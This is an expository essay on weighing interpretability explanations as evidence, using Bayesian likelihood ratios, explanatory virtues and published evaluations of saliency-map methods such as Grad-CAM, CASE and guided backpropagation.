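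Their defence still depends on the rival hypothesis. The calculation includes Shell Island by assuming that its unknown percentages average 50%. The same assumption about a heat map would mean that a false explanation produces a sensible-looking map half the time. If a true explanation does so 90% of the time, the ratio appears to be 1.8, but it is only 1.06 if false explanations actually do so 85% of the time. A guess of 50% is reasonable for pots from an unfamiliar island but much too low for a tool that highlights whatever catches the eye.

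How people frame a question may also matter. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), earlier research suggests that people compare hypotheses more readily when they have to choose between two actions than when they only have to decide which hypothesis is true.

### The loveliest and the likeliest explanation

Scientists often infer that an explanation is true because it explains the evidence well. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) separates two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one (a different use of the word from "likelihood" in Bayes' rule). The loveliest would give the most understanding if it were correct. Lipton's example of a likely but unlovely explanation is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". Similarly, the explanation that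 Claude reported 491 as the answer to its sum because its activations favoured 491 is almost certainly true but explains very little.

Lipton argues that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. Lovely explanations cover more phenomena, make more precise predictions, describe a mechanism, unify things that seemed unrelated, or simplify the overall picture. If explanations with these qualities tend to be true, a reader who finds an explanation satisfying has some reason to believe it.

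Lipton's best example also fits the likelihood ratio. The nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that almost all the women who caught childbed fever in his hospital were in one of its two maternity wards. An epidemic in the district would have affected both wards. Semmelweis inferred that medical students were carrying infection from autopsies to the first ward, the only one where they examined women. When he had them disinfect their hands, women there stopped catching the fever. The infection hypothesis is lovely because it explains the contrast between the wards, and it also makes that contrast much more probable than its rivals do. Lipton acknowledges that a critic could credit such successes to ordinary probability rather than explanatory quality, and replies that the close match between the two needs explaining.

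Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* for using explanatory virtues in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. They were responding partly to a case in which two teams had explained the same model in incompatible ways. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and they give most of their virtues a formula, which shows which part of Bayes' rule the virtue affects.

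Simplicity mostly affects the starting odds. One measure is $L(H)$, the number of bits it takes to state an explanation. If each extra bit halves the starting probability, then

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(H')} = 2^{L(H')-L(H)}$$

An explanation that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1, an advantage of about 30 decibans. This is a legitimate reason to believe it before any test. An output that fits the simpler explanation should raise those odds further only if that output was less probable under the rival.

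Simplicity is also hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three kinds of measure: the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and Lipton notes that rewording an explanation can change how simple it appears. Networks may also not be simple inside. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, but they accept that some models memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules. A strong preference for simple explanations would mislead researchers studying such a model.

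Precision makes some results more likely under an explanation and others less likely, so it strengthens the case for the explanation only when the predicted result occurs. Suppose a researcher silences one component of a language model to see which kind of arithmetic suffers most. Under a precise explanation, subtraction has a 70% probability of suffering most, and each of the three other operations has a 10% probability. Under a vaguer explanation, that the component "has to do with arithmetic", each operation has a 25% probability. If subtraction suffers most, the odds of the precise explanation relative to the vaguer one rise by a factor of 2.8. If multiplication does, those odds fall to 40% of what they were.

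Unification can also provide real evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation as the extent to which an explanation predicts several results together better than it predicts them one by one:

$$C(H) = \log \frac{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid H)}{\prod_i P(E_i \mid H)}$$

The total weight of evidence is then the sum of the weights of the separate results, plus $C(H) - C(H')$. For example, suppose one explanation is that two tasks share a mechanism, and its rival is that they have separate ones. Under both explanations, silencing a certain component has a 50% chance of impairing the first task and a 50% chance of impairing the second, so neither result alone favours either explanation. But the chance that both tasks are impaired is 50% if they share a mechanism, because silencing the component should then impair both or neither, and only 25% if the mechanisms are independent. If both are impaired,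 the ratio is 2 in favour of a shared mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as an explanation's success in predicting data that its creator didn't have. Once the data arrive, this is an ordinary likelihood. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the log-likelihood minus a penalty for complexity. If the penalty matches the starting probabilities, this means that no small edit would make the explanation more probable given the data.

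The virtues therefore justify some confidence in a satisfying explanation, but the reader has to know which virtue makes it satisfying and count that virtue only once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof, regardless of how satisfying it feels. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

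Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, instead considers finding explanations a goal of science in its own right, which a search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace. A researcher can share that goal and still need separate evidence that an explanation is true.

### Making explanations falsifiable

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but to use it to form hypotheses that a test could show to be false, and to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. They illustrate this with four versions of a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond more to one kind of input than to others.

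The weakest version of the hypothesis is that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. The next version predicts that researchers should find selective neurons if selectivity matters. This is falsifiable, but finding such neurons is weak evidence because they might exist even if selectivity didn't matter. A better version predicts that silencing them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version adds a rival hypothesis, that networks rely on patterns spread over many neurons. If single neurons matter, silencing those selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the rival is true, silencing the spread-out pattern should reduce accuracy more than silencing single neurons does.

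The second version is already falsifiable. Later versions increase the chance that the test will come out differently if the hypothesis is false.

Silencing a neuron is also a limited test, because the network learned its task with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond more to some classes than to others. The networks largely did not need this selectivity, and some performed better with the penalty. Many researchers had found selective neurons an appealing basis for understanding networks, but their appeal gave little reason to expect this result.

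In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable if people are to use them to evaluate models. They think recent work on causes and mechanisms comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but still has serious problems. Changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, or affects similar inputs differently, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. They rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and find that none meets all three standards.

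Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and chooses a masculine word for "doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron causes the masculine choice. The neuron might represent doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or it might represent men. Both explanations fit every training example equally well, so even a million examples would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who is a nurse, could separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues use the example to argue that an explanation must hold beyond the data that suggested it.

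### What people could do with saliency maps

Some researchers have tested saliency maps by measuring what people can do with them instead of asking whether people like them. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one for misunderstanding the directions. Everyone did two tasks. In the first, they saw examples from two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains, one of which had mistakenly been trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks. They then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

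One group received no maps. The other six received maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (a variant of gradient saliency) or an "oracle", either during training only or throughout. The researchers drew the oracle maps themselves. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the correct answer.

No group did significantly better than the group without maps, which scored 67.8% on choosing a model and 56.9% on predicting the effect of blurring. Even people who had the oracle throughout scored only 75.6% and 68.1%. The largest difference was on the first task, where people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 48.9%, but this fell just short of statistical significance. With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

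The participants' descriptions of the models are more revealing. The oracle helped more people notice that one model confused cars with buses and trains (41.7%, compared with 16.7% without maps). In the blurring task, the simplest pattern was that a model didn't change its answer if it had found no bus or train. Most people without maps (83.3%) mentioned this, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps wrote instead, "It looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

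A larger 2022 study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by Colin, Fel and colleagues, had found that maps can help in some situations. In its experiments, 1,150 people tried to learn a classifier's behaviour well enough to predict its answers. Each person saw five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some people also saw heat maps while learning, but nobody saw them during the tests, when a map might have given away the answer. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the classifier.

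There were three scenarios. One classifier told huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, another distinguished two families of leaves, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had seen no maps, and combined the scores from the three rounds. A score above 1 therefore means that the maps helped. These are the results for the control and four of the six methods:

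| Type of map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

By the last round of the husky test, people who had learned with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The gains were smaller in the leaf test, and no method helped in the fox test. A standard measure of faithfulness, based on how far the class score falls when the most highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods scored best on it.

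People can succeed at this task without finding the right mechanism, because a wrong rule can sometimes predict the right answers. But the pattern across the three scenarios fits the third premise well. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes were, the less the maps helped. For huskies and wolves, as for the dog in the snow, a map could help people tell whether the classifier was using the animal or the background. For foxes, Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know what the classifier responded to within a region, such as whether an ear was pointed or round, which a map doesn't show.

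## Saliency maps that barely change with the class

The fox maps failed partly because the two kinds of fox look alike, so the highlighted regions did too. But a map can also stay the same when the two classes have nothing in common. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence that it shows a husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same.

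The tool returns nearly the same map for "flute" as for "husky", so we would expect about the same map whether the marked region led the network toward "husky" or toward "flute". The likelihood ratio between those two claims is close to 1. Someone who saw only the husky map could miss this and conclude that the region made the network answer "husky". The map may still be evidence on other questions. Rudin accepts that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier doesn't use, but not what it does with the rest.

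Rudin complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label. Readers then can't see that the maps for other labels look the same. This may lead them to trust both the tool and the classifier, even though the maps could look just as good if the classifier were always wrong.

### How two classes get the same map

Grad-CAM's formula shows how this can happen. The activations of a convolutional layer form a stack of grids called channels, one for each filter, and each grid records where in the picture its filter responded. Selvaraju and colleagues compute a weight for each channel and then add up the grids:

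$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the grid for channel $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The first formula averages the gradient over the grid to get the weight $\alpha_k^c$. The second multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the results, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

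The class affects only the weights, so the grids are the same whether the user asks about huskies or flutes. If every active channel responds somewhere on the dog, the map for any class will either mark the dog or stay blank, because the map is a weighted sum of those channels' grids.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one active on a bird's head and the other equally active on its wing. The map weights them by 0.9 and 0.1 for class U and by 0.8 and 0.2 for class V, so it peaks on the head for both classes. Once the software rescales each map so that its highest value is bright red, the only visible difference is that the wing is slightly less faint for V.

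In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that when Grad-CAM uses the last layer before a linear classifier, its channel weights are proportional to the classifier's weights for that class, so classes with similar classifier weights must get similar maps. For their example photograph of a blue grosbeak, the maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala" are nearly identical. Both birds have blue bodies and differ mainly in wing colour. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, also found that Grad-CAM maps varied little on datasets of closely related classes, although Grad-CAM did best overall on their tests.

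Some older saliency methods produce maps that hardly change with the class. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) cites several groups who found this for guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which both alter the gradient.

Grad-CAM maps can change with the answer when the evidence for each answer is in a different part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" marked the cap. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" each marked the right animal.

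Selvaraju and colleagues then altered that photograph imperceptibly, so that the network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer" fell from 40% to almost zero, but the boxer map still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a boxer map centred on the dog is poor evidence about whether the network classifies the picture as a boxer.

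### Measuring the overlap

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often maps change with the class. For each image, they made one map for the network's most probable class and another for the second most probable. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated what share the two sets had in common. They sampled 1,000 images for each combination of model and dataset, and kept those the model had classified correctly. The datasets were ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-100, which has very small images in 100 categories.

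They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the overlap was typically below 50%. The test subtracts 50% from each image's overlap, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the negative differences with those of the positive ones. A small p-value means overlaps this far below 50% would be unlikely if the true median were 50% or more.

The table gives the p-values on ImageNet models for Grad-CAM, four related methods that weight the activations differently, and CASE, a new method that Williamson and colleagues propose. The last column shows the results of repeating the DenseNet test with maps from a different layer.

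| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

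DenseNet seems to be an exception, because every method passes on it when the maps are computed at the last convolution. Williamson and colleagues retrained it on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time. But when they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead, four of the six methods failed on the same network and images. The result therefore depended on the choice of layer, which many users leave at its default.

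Williamson and colleagues suggest that the last convolution is more selective. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels are active for a given class, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. But maps drawn from the last convolution leave out most of what the classifier uses, because DenseNet passes the output of each layer on to the later ones, and the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier.

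The 50% threshold is also generous. If two maps picked their brightest 5% of pixels independently, they would share about 5% of those pixels by chance. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 125 of 2,500 pixels, but a method can pass this test with a typical overlap of just under 1,250. Both maps should probably fall on the animal, so chance may be too strict a standard. But if the animal fills a quarter of the picture and each map picks pixels at random within it, the overlap is still only 20%. A method with a typical overlap of 45% would pass easily, given enough images.

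A large p-value also doesn't prove that a method ignores the class. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is compatible with a typical overlap slightly above or slightly below 50%. P-values that round to 1 are more informative. The test checks only for overlaps below 50%, so these values mean that the overlaps were clearly above 50%. Grad-CAM's p-values round to 1 on ResNet and VGG, so its two maps usually shared most of their brightest pixels on those models.

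Even a high overlap may be correct, because the two most probable classes are often close relatives, such as two breeds of terrier, and the network may rely on the head for both. A faithful tool should then highlight the head in both maps. As an invented example, suppose the probability of a high overlap is 90% if the tool ignores the class, and 70% if the tool is faithful and the breeds often share a region. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3 in favour of a faulty tool. Unrelated classes, such as a husky and a flute, make a better test. If a faithful tool would give a high overlap for that pair only 30% of the time, the ratio is 3.

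*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a similar earlier measure, which compares the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores. The drawback is that the image may contain nothing in favour of the lowest class. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* measured the distance between one method's maps for two classes. On some images the maps were almost identical. On others, the distance was large because one class had a negative score and its map was entirely blank. A blank map differs from every other map, but it doesn't show what separates the classes. The same effect may have helped Score-CAM, which passed the overlap test on ResNet even though Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their examples as often identical or absent.

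### Subtracting the rival class

CASE tries to remove whatever the classes have in common. For a class $u$, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$ and averages their gradients to get $\bar\gamma$. It then subtracts the part of $u$'s gradient, $\gamma_u$, that points in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\bar\gamma \cdot \bar\gamma}, \qquad r_u = \gamma_u - s\,\bar\gamma$$

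The dot between two gradients multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, and $r_u$ is the remainder used for the map. In the bird example, with V as the only rival of U, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the denominator is 0.68. CASE therefore multiplies (0.8, 0.2) by 0.74/0.68, or about 1.09, and subtracts the result from (0.9, 0.1), which leaves about (0.03, −0.12). Swapping the classes leaves about (−0.01, 0.11) for V. After ReLU removes the negative values, the map for U marks only the head and the map for V marks only the wing.

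Finer-CAM uses a simpler subtraction, taking the channel weights for one class and subtracting a fraction of the rival's weights. The user can choose the fraction, which is 0.6 by default, and how different the maps look depends partly on that choice. For the two birds, the default gives (0.42, −0.02) for U and (0.26, 0.14) for V, so both maps still peak on the head. Subtracting the rival's weights in full gives (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the maps separate completely.

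CASE and Finer-CAM show what favours one class over another, whereas Grad-CAM shows what raises a class's score. Grad-CAM is therefore right to mark the head for V, because the head raises V's score by 0.8. Zhang and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM's weakness lies in what it explains rather than in how it explains it. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the sky needs to know what raised the score, but one who wants to know how it tells two blue birds apart needs a comparison between the classes.

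CASE's success on the overlap test is less impressive than it looks, because the projection pushes similar classes apart whatever the network has learned. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If each class is the other's only rival, the projected gradients have a cosine similarity of exactly $-c$, so very similar classes end up with nearly opposite weights. For the two birds, the similarity goes from 0.99 to −0.99. Averaging three rivals loosens this relationship, and the second most probable class may not be among them. Still, CASE was likely to produce low overlap whether or not its maps marked the details that matter to the network.

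The projection can also remove most of the gradient. For U, the remaining gradient has 13% of its original length, and the software scales the resulting map to full brightness. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in every one at least one ten-thousandth of the original length remained. That rules out maps made of rounding errors, but a map made from 1% of the gradient would have passed the check and could look as definite as any other.

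A separate test measured how much the highlighted pixels mattered. Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the map for the correct class and recorded how far the network's confidence in that class fell. The average falls for CASE and Grad-CAM were 0.205 and 0.192 on ConvNeXt, 0.116 and 0.113 on DenseNet, 0.141 and 0.136 on ResNet, and 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG. None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant. CASE did better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt but worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG, so its greater class sensitivity did not come with consistently better results on this test.

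One reason, suggested by the bird example, is that a test using only the map for the correct class would miss an improvement in the map for its rival. CASE changes the map for V, but its map for U still peaks on the head, as Grad-CAM's does. Williamson and colleagues offer another possible reason: the features unique to a class may affect confidence less than the ones it shares with similar classes.

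Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that fits the comparison better. They remove the highlighted pixels and subtract the fall in the rival's confidence from the fall in the target's:

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

Here $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the network's confidence in the target class and in the most similar class, and the stars mark the values after removal. With the top 5% of pixels removed, adding Finer-CAM's subtraction to Grad-CAM raised this measure from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on another bird dataset, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. The gains are small, but the subtraction also improved LayerCAM and Score-CAM on all three datasets. This is better evidence than low overlap that the highlighted details separate the classes, because it comes from removing those details and measuring how the network's confidence changes.

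### Mosaics of several classes

Researchers can also avoid the problem of shared regions by putting each class in a different place. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, with two showing the target class and two showing other classes. They used each tool to explain the target class and calculated what share of the positive importance fell on the two target photographs. A tool whose maps did not depend on the class would score about 0.5.

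Grad-CAM's average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across twelve combinations of network and dataset. SmoothGrad's ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, and those of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, ranged from 0.50 to 0.69. Grad-CAM's success here is compatible with its failures on the overlap test, because a cat and a sports car activate different channels in different quarters of a mosaic, whereas two breeds of terrier may activate the same channels in the same place.

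The network, rather than the tool, can cause a low score. When Arias-Duart and colleagues combined peacocks with iguanas, one mosaic scored 0.82 and another only 0.49. In the second, the peacock map marked part of an iguana's head, mostly a round scale on its jowl that resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. The scale was hardly visible in the first mosaic. If the network does treat the scale as evidence for "peacock", the map was correct, even though marking the scale lowered the score.

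Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, compared an easy pair of classes, tabby cats and sports cars, with a hard pair, Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs. As they had expected, the share of importance on the correct photographs was much higher for the easy pair. They warn that a low score could mean either that the tool is poor or that the network can't tell the classes apart, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the network's accuracy. A high score can also mislead, because a tool that marked a single pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly while explaining almost nothing.

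Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, removed the ambiguity by altering the network. They gave each photograph in the mosaic its own copy of the final classifier and cut every connection from the other photographs. Only the top-left photograph could then affect the score the tool had to explain, so any importance the tool assigned elsewhere had to be a mistake. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner.

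Grad-CAM marked both photographs because it averages the gradient over the whole grid, so a channel that matters in the top-left corner gets a positive weight everywhere. The map then lights up wherever that channel is active, including a corner where the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients, which had done little better than chance on the other mosaics, was nearly perfect here because it gives no importance to disconnected pixels. Arias-Duart and colleagues' test could not have caught Grad-CAM's mistake, since it counts both photographs of the target class as correct.

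Part of the gap between the two tools on ordinary mosaics comes from where in the network people apply them. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network, while Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the final convolutional layer, the two tools located the target class about equally well.

### Explanations that fit every label

*Model explanations should be pragmatic* makes the connection with probability explicit. The undated post, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, considers somebody who is guessing the label $y$ of an input $x$ and then receives an explanation $e$:

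$$P(y \mid x, e) = \frac{P(e \mid x, y)}{P(e \mid x)}\,P(y \mid x)$$

If the explanation is equally likely under every label, the fraction is 1 and the guess shouldn't change. The post concludes that such an explanation has no value. It proposes training tools to produce explanations that help a listener guess more accurately, for example by rewarding a model when its explanation leads the listener to the right label.

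Selvaraju and colleagues had already run an experiment that comes close to measuring this. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object the map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's. If the workers were equally accurate for both objects, one worker's answer with Guided Grad-CAM had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, or 2 decibans. That is modest, given that the photographs were chosen because they contained two different objects, though the workers may have missed information in the maps.

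A map can help people guess correctly without showing how the network works, like the highlighted punctuation that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Conversely, a map that marks a terrier's head for both breeds doesn't help anyone guess the breed, but it may still be evidence against the hypothesis that the network relied on the grass.

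## Saliency maps that barely change with the model

A saliency map that looks the same for two classes may still depend on what the network has learned, but some maps barely depend even on that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages from images of their bones. They used a network trained for the task and another of the same design with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

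The second network had learned nothing, yet its map had the same bright areas as the first. The map's likelihood ratio between a trained network and an untrained one is therefore about 1, so the bright areas are little evidence of what the first network had learned to use. Adebayo and colleagues turned this comparison into two tests, which randomise the network's weights and the labels it learns from, respectively.

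### Randomising the weights

Cascading randomisation replaces the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then does the same to each layer below it in turn until no learned weights remain. After each step, the researchers made a new map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers each map depends on.

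They ran these tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance
- the same correlation after removing the plus and minus signs
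- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches
- the correlation between the maps' HOGs, which are summaries of the edge directions in each part of an image

As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures came out close to zero.

When the researchers randomised a network's weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, regardless of the number of randomised layers. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, also failed this test.

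Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two methods that failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which tabulates published results of these tests, lists the Grad-CAM family's result as partial or dependent on the variant.

### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In their example, diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, and if the explanations stayed the same, they could not have been about the relationship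 between scans and diagnoses.

The maps from gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have found it convincing.

### The resemblance to edge detection

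An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance, which was closest for guided backpropagation and its variants.

A very small network shows where the edges can come from. Suppose it slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of the total $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

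$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $w$ holds the filter's nine weights, and $a$ is 1 where the response was positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge shows up even when the nine weights are random.

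### Pictures that survive and signs that do not

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness), the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values in the maps. After several steps of randomisation, the bird was still visible in the Inception v3 maps, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

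The split arises because each pixel's score is its gradient multiplied by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on black, a background pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever its gradient is. A pixel in the digit has a value near 1, so its score is roughly its gradient. If the gradient is random, so is the score, which may be positive or negative. A display that ignores signs therefore shows a bright digit on a dark background for any network. A display that uses red for positive scores and blue for negative ones shows a speckled digit, with different speckles for each network.

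Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, had raised this objection to an earlier version of the work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black starting image must give them all a score of zero. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation between their absolute values, whatever the networks compute. If the other 20% of pixels have random scores, the correlation is about 0.98.

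When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. They found almost the same average correlation (0.424) between two maps made by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. They also point out that the scores in an Integrated Gradients map add up to the difference between the network's class score for the image and its score for the black starting image. This total shrank towards zero as they randomised the network, but rescaling every map to full brightness hides the change.

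Both displays come from the same calculation, but their likelihood ratios differ. A map shown with signs is good evidence that the network is not random, while a map shown without them is almost no evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Integrated Gradients as passing both tests, which is right only for readers who see the signs. Sundararajan and Taly say their result removes an argument against these methods but does not show that anyone should trust them.

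### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that on a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image. Their network has one layer of filters followed by a layer that computes the class scores. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th small patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ the weight that connects that filter's response at that patch to the class score. Up to a constant, the part of the map that comes from patch $j$ is

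$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]$$

The last factor keeps only the filters that responded to the patch. For the ordinary gradient, $h(V)=V$. Random weights are positive as often as negative, so the terms tend to cancel and leave noise.

Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero on the way back, so $h(V)=\max(V,0)$. No multiplier is negative any more, and the sum becomes a weighted total of the filters that responded. A random filter responds only if it points at least partly in the direction of the patch. Its components in other directions average out, which leaves

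$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. With enough filters, the sum therefore points in the direction of the patch itself, and the patches together make up the picture. The class has dropped out of the formula. For 3 by 3 colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

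Training changes the result somewhat. Trained filters no longer point in every direction, so some patches get no response and disappear from the map. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges, which removes smooth areas such as clear sky. The rest looks like a drawing of the object.

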